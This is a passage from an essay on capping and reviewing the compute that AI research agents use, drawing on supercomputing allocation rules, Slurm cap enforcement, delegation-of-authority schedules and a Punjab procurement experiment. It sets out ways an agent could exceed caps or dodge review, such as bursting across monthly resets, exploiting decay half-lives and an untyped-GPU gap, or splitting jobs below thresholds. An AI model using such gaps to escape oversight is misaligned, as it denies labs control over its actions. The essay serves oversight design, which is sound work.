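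Public supercomputing centres have long granted time in advance, and their rules are much more detailed than anything AI labs have published. In the United States, many academic researchers apply through ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on computers funded largely by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Most projects receive credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, a credit is worth about one hour on one processor core, and a GPU-hour requires more credits. If a GPU-hour required 40 credits, for example, the smallest kind of project could get up to 10,000 GPU-hours.

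ACCESS's *Project Types* divides projects into four tiers, and the paperwork grows with the amount:

| Tier | Credit limit | Main document | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Abstract | Check of eligibility and suitability |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Panel members judge merit |
| Maximize | None; awarded in machine time | Ten pages, plus performance data | Full panel, twice a year |

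Requests in the first three tiers usually get an answer within two weeks, but Maximize requests take longer. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* gives July 31, 2026 as the last day to apply for awards that start on October 1. Reviewers want applicants to justify the number of repeated runs, the size of each problem and the length of each calculation, and they can reject an application solely because it lacks performance measurements.

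An AI research agent would struggle to justify its runs this way because it chooses each experiment after seeing the last. ACCESS accepts that some plans are better expressed as estimates of total use, based on earlier experience. A lab could likewise give the agent a few hundred GPU-hours for a trial and set its quota based on the results.

ACCESS also keeps some control after the award. It releases up to half of a tier's credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of at most three pages. *Use credits*, from ACCESS, explains that each machine's operators can approve, change or decline an exchange of credits for time on it. Splitting the release of an agent's quota in the same way would halve C, provided that someone checked how the agent used the first half, without relying on the agent's own progress report, before releasing the second.

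The panels rarely cut requests by much. In the Maximize round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects, which received on average 90% of what they requested (ACCESS, 2025). As with approvals of permission prompts, this high rate doesn't show how carefully the panels read the requests, since applicants know the criteria in advance and ACCESS had machine time to spare.

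The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives much bigger projects time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the world's largest supercomputers. OLCF (2026), which operates Frontier, reported that 75 projects share 60% of the available time in 2026. For 2027, INCITE's *Call for Proposals* lists expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, where a node is one of the computers in the machine. A Frontier node has four GPUs, so an award of 500,000 node-hours there is about 2 million GPU-hours. Applicants who want more than 2 million node-hours should discuss it with the programme's managers first.

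INCITE reviews each proposal twice. Panels of scientists judge its merit, and the computing centres judge whether the team's software is ready for the machine. Awards can run for one to three years. On renewal, INCITE (2026) has reviewers check whether the project met its milestones and whether its scope has changed. A reviewer could check the same two things for an agent's project, which may well have drifted from its original purpose after several thousand experiments.

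Researchers who aren't ready for INCITE can ask a centre for director's discretionary time. The DOE Office of Science's *FAQ Detail* describes these awards as generally small and exploratory, and ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, offers them partly to help teams prepare for bigger programmes. In 2013, an internal council and independent referees reviewed every discretionary request at Oak Ridge, according to OLCF's *Project Allocation Requests*.

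The Energy Department's research programmes distribute most of the computing time at NERSC, each from its own pool. NERSC staff decide on exploratory, educational and director's reserve projects. The application form described in NERSC's *ERCAP 2026 Guidance* alerts applicants who request more than 10% of a programme's pool. Applicants for GPU time must show that their code is ready to use it.

None of these programmes grants a strict standing quota, because continuing for another term normally takes a new decision. ACCESS lets projects without a research grant extend for a year at a time, up to five years, but only within the same credit limit. A lab that automatically renewed an agent's 10,000 GPU-hours every month would be more lenient than any of these programmes.

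### After the budget runs out

An ACCESS project that runs out of credits can request a one-time supplement or apply to the next tier, where the review is stricter. A lab would also want heavy use by its agents to lead to closer review.

NERSC still lets such projects run jobs, but only in a queue called overrun, which is free but has the lowest priority. Other work can sometimes interrupt overrun jobs after two hours. This arrangement addresses Kay and Lauder's objection that fixed budgets lock users out of an idle machine. But if a lab gave its agents an overrun queue, an agent could exhaust its quota and then continue on every idle GPU, as it could under fair share, so the quota would limit only its use of the normal queues.

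NERSC also finalises its accounts once a day and acts on negative balances then. If an agent's quota were checked only on that schedule, an agent with one GPU-hour left after the morning update could run 64 GPUs until the next update and use 1,536 GPU-hours.

A budget's unit can be misleading, because charged hours can differ from actual hours. NERSC charges for the nodes a job holds, whether or not the job uses them, and multiplies the charge by a factor that depends on the queue. According to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, jobs that accept interruption are charged at the full rate for two hours and then at a quarter or half of it. At the quarter rate, a 24-hour job is charged as 2 + 22 × 0.25 = 7.5 hours, so a quota of 10,000 charged GPU-hours would allow 32,000 actual GPU-hours of such jobs. The discount makes sense for filling gaps in the schedule, but a lab that wants to limit unobserved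 compute has to count actual GPU-hours.

### How Slurm enforces a cap

Slurm's setting for such caps is GrpTRESMins, which counts minutes of use of trackable resources (TRES), such as processors and GPUs. A cap of 10,000 GPU-hours is therefore entered as 600,000, and an administrator who typed 10,000 by mistake would grant the agent only 167 GPU-hours. The cap has no effect until an administrator turns on enforcement.

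They can choose between two kinds of enforcement. Suppose an agent has used 9,900 of its 10,000 GPU-hours and submits the confirmation run from earlier, which needs 64 GPUs for 20 hours. Under the basic option, "limits", Slurm starts the job because the agent is still below its cap. The job uses up the remaining 100 GPU-hours in just over an hour and a half. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, Slurm then kills it, along with everything else the agent is running on GPUs. Unless the job saved its progress, those 100 GPU-hours are wasted.

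Under the stricter option, "safe", Slurm starts a job only if it can finish within the cap. The confirmation run would wait in the queue, and the agent could use its last 100 GPU-hours on something smaller. Safe mode is clearly better for long training runs, but a job started under it will keep running even if an administrator lowers the cap. If a researcher notices an agent doing something strange, someone has to cancel the current job rather than just cut the agent's quota.

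The basic option may not work as SchedMD describes. In *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins* (Thompson and Nielsen, 2023), an exchange on a mailing list for Slurm users, Thompson reported a test in which recorded usage rose only when a job ended. Slurm refused new jobs after the cap was reached but didn't stop the running ones. On that cluster, the confirmation run would have finished, bringing the agent to 11,180 GPU-hours. An agent that had filled 1,000 GPUs with 24-hour jobs just before reaching its cap could have exceeded it by almost 24,000 GPU-hours. The result comes from one test and may reflect that cluster's Slurm version or settings, but repeating the test takes only a few GPU-minutes.

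An agent could also get past some of Slurm's limits by accident. SchedMD warns that if administrators limit a particular model of GPU, Slurm doesn't apply the limit to a job that simply asks for "a GPU", even if the job gets that model. An agent that tries different ways of writing a request until one works might well find this gap. SchedMD suggests a short script that rejects GPU requests that don't name a model.

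### What a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours allows

A cap also needs a rule for when old usage stops counting. Slurm can reset recorded usage to zero at regular intervals or let it decay gradually. Either way, an agent with a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours can use much more than that in a month.

Suppose a monthly quota of 10,000 GPU-hours resets at midnight on the first. On a cluster with 1,000 free GPUs, an agent could use one quota in the last ten hours of a month and another in the first ten hours of the next, for a total of 20,000 GPU-hours in less than a day, without breaking any rule. It could also use three quotas in 30 days, with one on January 31, one during February and one on March 1. If the agent were also limited to 64 GPUs at a time, using 20,000 GPU-hours would take 13 days, which would give a weekly reviewer time to notice.

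With decay, no single date matters. If recorded usage has a half-life of 14 days, it shrinks each day by a fraction of

ln 2 / 14 ≈ 0.0495

or about 5%. An agent that has just reached the cap gets room for

10,000 × 0.0495 ≈ 495 GPU-hours a day

and can continue at that rate indefinitely. Starting from zero, it could use 10,000 GPU-hours at once and 495 a day after that, which comes to about 24,900 in 30 days.

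The half-life matters as much as the cap. Slurm's default of seven days doubles the daily amount to about 990 GPU-hours, so an administrator who set the cap to 10,000 GPU-hours and kept the default half-life would allow nearly 40,000 in the first 30 days.

| Rule for a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours | Most in 24 hours | Most in 30 days | Most in the first calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset or decay | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
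| Monthly reset | 20,000 | 20,000 (30,000 around February) | 120,000 |
| Decay, 14-day half-life | 10,500 | 24,900 | 191,000 |
| Decay, 7-day half-life | 11,000 | 39,700 | 371,000 |

With a 14-day half-life, a lab that wants a long-run average of 10,000 GPU-hours per 30 days should set the cap to about 6,700 GPU-hours. The agent could still use 16,700 in its first 30 days.

Slurm normally uses the same half-life for these caps and for fair share. If administrators shorten it so that heavy users recover their priority sooner, they also loosen every decaying cap on the cluster, perhaps without realising it. They can avoid this with the NoDecay flag, which makes a cap count all usage in full until someone resets it.

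NSC, a Swedish supercomputing centre, has a decaying cap. Projects may exceed their allocation, since the machine costs about the same whether or not anyone uses it, but NSC's *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use* sets the limit at 1.5 times the allocation. NSC added the limit mainly because of a "weekend" effect, in which a low-priority project could start many jobs of up to seven days on a quiet Sunday evening and block more important work until the following weekend. An agent that submits jobs at any hour would find these quiet periods more often than people do.

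NSC stresses that the limit isn't a moving 30-day window, which suggests that users found it confusing. A project can hit the limit after using less than its monthly allocation, if most of the use was recent, or avoid it after using more. NSC also tells users not to rely too heavily on its forecast of when a blocked project can run again. When enough of the machine is idle, NSC starts blocked projects' shorter jobs anyway, but this happens only a few times a year, such as at Christmas. A monthly reset is much easier for people and agents to plan around, though it allows a burst of use at the boundary between months.

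### Spending before the deadline

A reset also gives users a reason to spend whatever is left. US government agencies usually lose money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney found that 8.7% of these agencies' spending for the year took place in the last week, about four and a half times an even weekly share, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

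The late projects were also worse. Evaluators gave one of the two lowest scores to 25.8% of the projects that began in the last week, compared with 3.0% of those from the rest of the year. Rushed planning is one explanation. Agencies may also have saved their least valuable projects for last, in which case more time wouldn't have improved them much. However, the Department of Justice can carry some of its money over to the next year, and its projects didn't get worse at year-end. This suggests that the deadline causes much of the drop in quality, though a single department could differ from the others in many ways.

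Computing allocations create the same incentive. ACCESS projects forfeit whatever they haven't used when the allocation ends, and for Maximize projects, a large unused balance may also reduce the next award. At NERSC, most allocations from 2023 didn't carry over into 2024. A researcher whose agent has 3,000 GPU-hours left just before the deadline could have it repeat old experiments with new random seeds, which would look like careful research. The agent might do this unprompted if told to get the best result the budget allows. An agent can also use up its balance much faster than a government office can, because it doesn't have to find a contractor first.

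Some centres take back unused time in stages. EMSL's *Lack of Use* describes a US research laboratory that cancels unused time every quarter for large allocations and every six months for small ones, but always leaves a project at least as much time as it would have left if it had used its allocation evenly. In an example from NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions*, a project that used 36% of its first-quarter share loses about half of that share. Staged recovery lets a centre give unused time to someone else while it is still useful. But a project that is behind schedule faces several deadlines a year instead of one, and may rush before each.

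Letting agents keep unused quota would remove the reason to rush, as it apparently did at the Department of Justice. It would also increase the amount of compute they could use unobserved. An agent that saved a monthly quota of 10,000 GPU-hours for six months could use 70,000 in the seventh. A lab could cap the carryover at one month's quota, or allow it only after someone has examined the previous month's work.

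Decaying caps have no final day, so they avoid the rush at the end. But once recorded usage has fallen close to zero, waiting longer frees almost no more of the cap, so the agent has a constant, mild incentive to keep the GPUs busy.

### Bitcoin on a research allocation

A cap limits how much compute an agent uses, but not what the agent uses it for. The best-documented case of misuse on research supercomputers involves a person. In a March 2014 report to Congress, the inspector general of the National Science Foundation (NSF) described a researcher who used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The machine time was worth over $150,000, and the bitcoins were worth between $8,000 and $10,000 when mined.

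NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* describes a researcher, an authorised user, who mined cryptocurrency with computing time granted to NSF-funded projects. Reviewers had approved those projects, and the mining used the same processors and accounts as the approved research.

Staff at one of the centres discovered the mining after noticing unusual behaviour in the account one weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They closed it and checked whether someone had stolen the account. The user said the programs were part of his research, which later turned out to be untrue. The centre alerted the other NSF-funded centres, one of which found more mining under the same user's account. His home institution then found that he had also mined Litecoin, another digital currency, on its own machines.

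Neither account of the case mentions a quota exposing him. He was caught because mining required contact with the outside world at an odd time and because the staff didn't accept his explanation. A more careful miner might have gone unnoticed, and inspectors' reports include only the cases someone discovers, so this case is weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

During the investigation, both centres also froze the accounts of the user's whole research group and stopped all its running jobs. The inspector general didn't find enough evidence of unauthorised access for a criminal prosecution, and the user eventually agreed to community service and a voluntary exclusion. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) says that an auction of the bitcoin returned almost $820,000 to the NSF, more than five times the cost of the computing.

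An agent could misuse its quota in ways that are harder to notice. For example, it could train a model that nobody had asked for on data already on the cluster, without needing a connection abroad. Its jobs would look much like approved ones, and working at weekends is normal for an agent. If its quota were 10,000 GPU-hours, it could use all of them on such a run before the cap had any effect.

A reviewer can compare the jobs with the project's proposal. The two centres could rule that mining was unauthorised because it was unrelated to the projects that had received the time. A purpose such as "compare twelve orderings of the training data for a small model" would make an unrelated training run easy to recognise, while "improve our models" would cover almost anything. But with a narrow purpose, the agent has to ask for a new quota whenever its results suggest a different experiment.

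## Spending limits by rank and escalation by size

Under spending limits, the size of a job determines who must approve it, so an agent can run a small experiment without new approval even if earlier results have taken it in a new direction. Universities, companies and governments already control money this way, using written schedules of who may commit how much without asking a superior. These schedules are usually called delegations of authority.

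### Who may sign for how much

Under Dartmouth College's *Signature Authority Policy*, nobody may commit the college's money unless the policy gives them authority, and anyone who signs without it may be personally liable. A lecturer can commit up to $25,000, a research associate up to $100,000, and a professor or research scientist up to $350,000. In the academic faculties, anything larger needs approval from a dean and either the chief financial officer or the executive vice president. Above $1.5 million, the president or provost must also approve.

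Large commitments at the college therefore need signatures from several people, not just from someone more senior. The dean approves the content of the work, and the officers outside the faculty approve the spending. A lab could split approval of a large training run the same way, with a researcher judging whether the experiment makes sense and the cluster's manager judging whether the lab can spare the GPUs.

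The *Delegation of Authority 2024 Policy* (2024) of Great Plains College, a smaller Canadian college, sets limits from $25,000 for most managers to $500,000 for the president. These limits apply only within each person's own budget, so a manager with $10,000 left can't approve a $25,000 purchase. A lab would want the same condition, so an agent that may launch any job under 2,000 GPU-hours would still need a quota for its total use.

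SJVN's *Delegation of Powers* (2026) lets the chairman of the Indian state-controlled power company award construction and supply contracts of up to ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees). A committee of directors can award contracts of up to ₹300 crore, and the board decides on anything above that.

### What counts as one commitment

How much a per-commitment limit restricts spending depends on what counts as a single commitment. Great Plains College applies its limits to the total cost of a transaction, so a manager can't get around them by having the supplier send two invoices. Dartmouth College adds up all the years of a multi-year contract. Lawyers must review the contract if the total is above $500,000, and the board's chair must be told if it is above $7 million.

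Training runs need a similar rule because one run often consists of several jobs. If a run crashes and resumes from its last saved progress, the scheduler records a new job. A run made up of three jobs of 900 GPU-hours each uses 2,700 in total, but no single job would reach a 2,000 GPU-hour threshold. An agent could also deliberately split a run to stay below the threshold.

Commitments also grow after someone approves them. SJVN sends a contract back to its board if changes raise the price by more than 25% or ₹150 crore, whichever is less. The fixed amount limits increases on the biggest contracts, where 25% would be a large sum. A lab could similarly let an approved run grow by up to 25% or 2,000 GPU-hours, whichever is less, without a new decision. A 20,000 GPU-hour run could then reach 22,000, compared with 25,000 under the percentage limit alone.

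### Passing authority on

Most schedules let people delegate some of their authority, within limits. Under the University of Saskatchewan's *Authorization and Approval*, people can delegate only the authority of their own position, and the recipient can pass it on again only for a type of contract that a vice-president has already approved. With such a rule, a researcher could give an agent authority to launch jobs, but the agent couldn't give that authority to its sub-agents. The sub-agents could still write code and propose experiments, but the main agent would have to submit the jobs. Dartmouth College's controller's office keeps a record of every delegation. A similar record would help a lab work out who authorised a particular agent.

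The schedules also stop people from approving their own spending. Dartmouth College employees may not approve their own expenses or those of a peer or superior, and whoever approves an invoice can't release the wire payment for it. For an AI agent, a second copy of the same model is a peer at best, since it may well share the first copy's mistakes. Berkeley Lab goes further by having managers approve a purchase but letting only procurement staff commit the money, which they do by sending the order after all the approvals are in. A GPU scheduler could play the same role by starting a large job only after it receives a valid approval from someone other than the agent.

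Approvers aren't always available. SJVN lets an officer who can't reach a superior use powers up to two levels above their own, within a ceiling, if waiting would cause damage or cost the company money. The officer must record why the matter was urgent and seek approval within 14 days. Most training runs wouldn't qualify because they can wait. An agent using 64 GPUs could also use 21,504 GPU-hours in 14 days before anyone reviewed its decision. Dartmouth College instead lets senior administrators name stand-ins while they are away. A lab could similarly keep someone on call at night to approve large jobs.

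### Small purchases in the US government

The US government applies much lighter purchasing rules below a single dollar amount, called the micro-purchase threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials can make these purchases with a government purchase card. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the threshold from $10,000 to $15,000, effective October 1, 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, $15,000 would pay for 7,500 GPU-hours, nearly six times the confirmation run described earlier.

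The threshold has risen sixfold since 1994, when it was $2,500, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. Some increases only corrected for inflation, which makes a fixed limit stricter every year. Others were meant to loosen the limit, such as the increase from $3,500 to $10,000 in 2020.

If a lab sets a limit in GPU-hours and then replaces its chips with ones that are twice as fast, an agent can do twice as much computation without asking. A limit in dollars buys fewer GPU-hours when GPU rents go up. At $2.80 per GPU-hour, 40% more than in the example, $15,000 would buy only about 5,400 GPU-hours. The lab has to revisit the limit regularly whichever unit it chooses.

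### Petty cash in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a large experiment, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, that tested what happens when officials no longer need prior approval for small purchases. It involved about 600 officers who bought supplies such as paper and cleaning products for public offices. Normally, after an officer received the goods, an independent monitor had to approve the paperwork before the supplier was paid, and could delay payment by asking for more documents.

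The researchers randomly divided the offices into four groups. Officers in the first group got more autonomy. Each received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000, or 10% of an average officer's budget) to spend without prior approval, and for everything else the monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Officers in the second group could earn bonuses for getting good value, the third group got both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before.

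Autonomy lowered prices by about 9%, with no sign that officers bought worse goods or different quantities. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, which could have been chance. The officers got the fixed list and the cash together, so the list may have contributed as much as the cash.

Autonomy lowered prices by up to 20% under the slowest monitors but made no difference under those who approved purchases promptly. Bandiera and colleagues judged monitors' speed by how many purchases they approved in the last month of the fiscal year, when unspent budgets were about to lapse. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the average result.

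Auditors still reviewed the officers' cash spending after the end of the year, and it required the same paperwork as any other spending. The experiment removed only the check beforehand. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, therefore recommends greater autonomy together with rigorous audits afterwards. An agent would have to be audited much sooner, because the compute it uses before the audit is unobserved.

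### When a monitor makes things worse

Bandiera and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which officers and monitors can each be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or just lazy. To draw a chart of the model, they assumed these prices for the same item:

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

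A good monitor saves 10 when the officer is bad and nothing when the officer is good. A bad monitor adds 35 to a good officer's price, for example because suppliers charge more when they expect late payment, and 15 to a bad officer's. If q is the share of bad officers and m the share of bad monitors, then removing the monitors changes the average price by

10q(1 − m) − 15qm − 35(1 − q)m

If one officer in five is bad, this comes to 2 − 33m, so monitors lower prices only if fewer than about 6% of monitors are bad. If half the officers are bad, that threshold rises to about 17%. Monitors who are no better than the officers always raise prices in this model. With 20% of each group bad, removing the monitors would save 4.6 per item.

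Part of this applies to AI agents. A slow reviewer delays good experiments as well as bad ones, and a tired reviewer may approve bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the planted commands. The agent usually has more information than the reviewer about why it needs a job, much as a local officer knows more about local suppliers.

But the model assumes that a bad officer can do only limited damage, which is much less safe to assume of an agent. In the table, a bad officer with no monitor overpays by 23%. A bad agent could do something far worse than waste compute. If the 10 in the formula were raised to 1,000 to reflect that, and one officer in five were bad, monitors would be worth having unless about 87% of the monitors were bad. The case for letting agents run small jobs without approval therefore depends on small jobs being unable to do much harm.

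Agents also differ less from each other than officers do. Among 600 officers, a few bad ones affect only their own offices. Copies of one model may all be good or all be bad in the same way, so a lab that gives 600 of them autonomy can't count on the good ones to limit the damage. An officer may also behave well because a bad audit could ruin a career, but an agent has no career to lose, so auditing it helps only if the lab acts on the result, for example by lowering the agent's limit.

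The experiment doesn't show whether AI agents with more autonomy would use more compute. The Punjab officers bought what teachers and other staff had asked for, and could decide only how to buy it. An AI research agent also decides how many experiments to run. The officers could also spend only a small share of their budget without prior approval. An agent that can launch jobs using a quarter of a lab's GPU-hours without review has much more freedom than an officer with 10% of the budget in cash.

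### An illustrative schedule in GPU-hours

Suppose a lab's agents submit 1,000 jobs in a week: 950 of 10 GPU-hours, 45 of 500 and 5 of 20,000. That is 132,000 GPU-hours in total. The lab could sort the jobs into three tiers:

| Size of job | Who must agree | Jobs | GPU-hours | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 GPU-hours | Nobody | 950 | 9,500 | 7% |
| 100 to 2,000 | The researcher who set the task | 45 | 22,500 | 17% |
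| Above 2,000 | The researcher and the cluster's manager | 5 | 100,000 | 76% |

If people reviewed only the jobs above 2,000 GPU-hours, they would do 5 reviews and cover 76% of the compute. Lowering the threshold to 100 GPU-hours would raise that to 50 reviews and 93%. Covering the remaining 7% would take another 950 reviews.

If each job takes ten minutes to review, an hour of reviewing covers jobs totaling 120,000 GPU-hours in the top tier, 3,000 in the middle tier and 60 in the bottom tier. Reviewers' time is better spent on the top tier, where each job costs $40,000, than on the bottom tier, where each costs $20.

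The right threshold depends partly on how much reviewing people can do. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes giving agents an "autonomy budget" that limits money, compute, risk and human attention, so an agent can run out of reviewers' time before it runs out of GPUs. A lab with one hour of reviewing time a week could review the 5 large jobs but not the other 45, while a full working day would be just about enough for all 50. Bhati hasn't tested the proposal, and measuring a reviewer's attention or an agent's risk would be much harder than counting GPU-hours.

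The schedule relies on the job size an agent states at submission. The stated size is more reliable than most cost estimates in business because the scheduler enforces the time limit, but agents may request more time than they need. If an agent requests 8 GPUs for 24 hours when the job needs them for only one, the job counts as 192 GPU-hours and would go to a researcher instead of starting at once. This would give agents a reason to keep their time limits realistic.

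A higher threshold also reduces waiting. With a threshold of 2,000 GPU-hours, the confirmation run could start at night before anyone had read its code, but with a threshold of 100, it would wait until the researcher arrived in the morning.

The 76% and 93% figures describe the jobs the agents submitted and do not limit what they could have submitted. An agent with 64 GPUs could run only jobs of under 100 GPU-hours all week and use 10,752 GPU-hours without review.

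### Job sizes at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Job sizes on real clusters can vary even more than in the example. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of jobs from 2023 on Kalos and Seren, two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory with 4,704 GPUs between them. On Kalos, pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test a model's abilities, accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time. The average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job, while the largest jobs in the example week are 2,000 times the size of the smallest.

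Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in the six months, of which about 640 were pretraining jobs. A person could have reviewed all of the pretraining jobs at a rate of about 24 a week. Many of them were probably restarts after hardware failures, which a reviewer who already knew the code could approve quickly.

Size-based review would have worked less well on Seren, where pretraining made up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of GPU time. Seren ran 664,000 GPU jobs, so covering this smaller share of the compute would have taken about 6,000 reviews, or nearly 230 a week. Its pretraining jobs were also smaller, averaging at most about 1,200 GPU-hours even if all 2,288 of Seren's GPUs had run without a break. A threshold of 2,000 GPU-hours that suited Kalos could have missed many of them.

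The published figures group jobs by type and number of GPUs, so they don't show exactly how many jobs would exceed a threshold in GPU-hours. The number of GPUs may be a good enough substitute on some clusters. On Kalos, jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 96% of GPU time. But on a cluster that Alibaba studied in 2020, single-GPU jobs used over 68%, so reviewing only jobs with many GPUs would have missed most of the compute.

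About 40% of the jobs at the Shanghai laboratory failed, often because of coding or configuration errors that appeared soon after the start. A reviewer there would have read many requests for jobs that used almost no compute. If agents had to complete a short trial run before requesting a large job, as the agent in the invented example did, they would find many of these errors before anyone reviewed the request.

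The jobs in this trace date from before labs relied on AI research agents, which could shift compute towards either small or large jobs. SkyPilot's 910 experiments averaged 0.14 GPU-hours each, so a threshold of 100 GPU-hours would have caught none of them. But in the invented project with twelve data orderings, one confirmation run used nearly three quarters of the compute. A lab can check which pattern its own agents follow by sorting a month of jobs from its scheduler's log by size, and would need to repeat this as the agents' behaviour changes.

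### Approving rules instead of jobs

A spending limit lets people approve a rule once and leave the small decisions to others. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes doing this for all the conditions under which an AI agent may act, not just the amount it may spend. The paper calls the set of permitted actions a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks when an action is close to the boundary, and escalates to a person or does nothing when an action falls outside it.

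An action belongs in the envelope if it fits the task as the person meant it, relies on permitted information, uses a permitted method and stays within the agent's authority. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may hold a new fare by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare is at most $200 higher. It must ask a person about international flights.

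For the data-ordering project, the envelope might allow the agent to train small models on the project's own dataset if each job saves its progress hourly and needs at most 2,000 GPU-hours. The agent would ask before running a job of 1,950 GPU-hours, because that is close to the limit. A job on a different dataset would be outside the envelope even if it needed only 5 GPU-hours, although a size limit alone would have let the agent launch it without telling anyone.

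Software can easily check some of these conditions. A scheduler can multiply GPUs by hours, and a storage system can refuse access to the wrong dataset. Deciding whether a job helps to compare data orderings takes judgement. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting the agent act if it is likely enough that all four conditions hold, and requiring more certainty for more serious actions. Suppose a lab accepted 90% certainty for jobs of 10 GPU-hours. About 95 of the 950 small jobs in the example week might then fall outside the envelope, but they would use only 950 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the week's compute. The same error rate for jobs of 20,000 GPU-hours would put far more compute outside the envelope. Someone other than the agent would also have to estimate the certainty, because otherwise the agent would be deciding the extent of its own authority.

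Armesto and Kolb also propose ways to measure whether an envelope works, such as the share of escalations in which a person's review changed the outcome or confirmed that the case needed approval. If researchers approved all 45 medium-sized jobs every week for months without changing anything, a lab might reasonably raise its threshold, but the researchers might also have stopped reading the requests. Before giving the agents more freedom, the lab could test for this by planting a few bad requests, as Anthropic did.

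The proposal is a framework without experimental results, and its authors are executives at a company that develops this kind of software. They acknowledge that a bad rule can authorise a harmful action, and that an agent may be allowed to take each of several steps but not all of them together. Yan's participants found it hard to write good rules in advance even for simple tasks, and a researcher who writes an envelope for six months of experiments has to anticipate far more.

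## Whether small jobs and sub-agents add up past a limit

If a lab requires approval only for jobs above 500 GPU-hours, an agent can run 40 jobs of 490 GPU-hours each without approval. Together they use 19,600 GPU-hours, which cost $39,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. Critics of spending limits say that they bound only each request, which is true of this threshold because it applies to each job separately. A cap on the sum of all jobs does bound the agent's total use, as defenders of limits say, as long as the lab counts every job against it, including those that the agent's sub-agents launch.

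### Adding jobs together

To cap the sum, a lab needs an aggregation window, the period over which it adds up the compute used by separate jobs and compares the total with the limit. Suppose the cap is 5,000 GPU-hours in any seven days. Ten jobs of 490 GPU-hours each use 4,900. An eleventh would bring the total to 5,390, so the scheduler refuses it or sends it to a person. The agent would reach the same limit with 5,000 jobs of one GPU-hour, or with roughly 35,000 experiments as small as SkyPilot's.

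Sending the eleventh job to a person is more useful than refusing it, provided the person also examines the ten jobs before it. The eleventh is no more unusual than the others, so reading it alone would reveal little. If each review restarts the count, the 40 jobs need three reviews, and the agent never has more than 5,000 GPU-hours unreviewed. Without reviews, the cap only slows the agent down, since at 5,000 GPU-hours a week it can still use about 260,000 in a year.

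The length of the window matters as well. The four rules below all allow about 5,000 GPU-hours a week on average, but they differ in how much an agent can use in one day on a cluster with 1,000 free GPUs:

| Rolling cap, in GPU-hours | Most in 24 hours | Room for the 1,280 GPU-hour confirmation run? |
|---|---|---|
| 714 in 24 hours | 714 | No |
| 5,000 in 7 days | 5,000 | Yes |
| 21,400 in 30 days | 21,400 | Yes |
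| 2,000 in 24 hours and 5,000 in 7 days | 2,000 | Yes |

A short window prevents bursts but also blocks large, legitimate runs, while a long one allows both. Combining two windows reduces both problems. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, combines rolling 24-hour and seven-day limits with a calendar-month limit. Wang acknowledges that an agent could still spend its whole remaining daily budget within seconds. Compute takes longer to use. Even if an agent launches 5,000 GPU-hours of jobs in one second, 1,000 GPUs need five hours to run them, so someone who gets an alert at launch can cancel most of the work.

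Separate limits for each category can also allow more spending in total than intended. Wang's protocol sets a limit for each currency and never converts between them, so there is no combined cap. Similarly, a lab that allowed 5,000 GPU-hours a week on new chips and another 5,000 on old ones would be allowing 10,000 in total. If an agent has several spending policies, Wang's protocol approves a payment that satisfies any one of them. The effective limit is therefore that of the most generous policy, which is easy to forget when adding a temporary exception.

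### Many small jobs are normal

Research ordinarily consists of many small jobs, as it did in SkyPilot's run and on Shanghai's Kalos cluster. An agent that submits 40 jobs of 490 GPU-hours may have had 40 separate comparisons to make. It may also have known about the review threshold and sized its jobs to stay under it.

Small requests can add up to a large bill even when nobody intends it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a late-2025 case in which two of four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill for model use came to $47,000, though no single message would have reached a sensible approval threshold.

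Job sizes give somewhat better evidence of deliberate splitting. If an agent's log shows 40 jobs between 450 and 500 GPU-hours and only two between 500 and 550, the threshold is probably influencing its requests. The lab could check by lowering the threshold to 400 for randomly chosen agents and seeing whether their jobs shrink too. Even if they did, this would show only that agents respond to the limit. The evidence would be stronger if an agent had planned one long run and then cut it into pieces, each continuing from the saved progress of the last.

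Great Plains College counts the total cost of a transaction, which works when the pieces clearly belong together. A scheduler could do the same for a training run by adding up all the jobs that load the same saved progress. Forty experiments with different settings have no such link, so a researcher could reasonably call them one project or forty separate ones.

In the Punjab procurement experiment, each officer had a fixed total of cash, so splitting a purchase gave them no extra money. Under a rolling cap on GPU-hours, splitting a job likewise gives an agent no extra compute, so nobody has to prove what the agent intended. Intent still matters when the lab decides whether to raise that agent's cap.

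### Budgets for sub-agents

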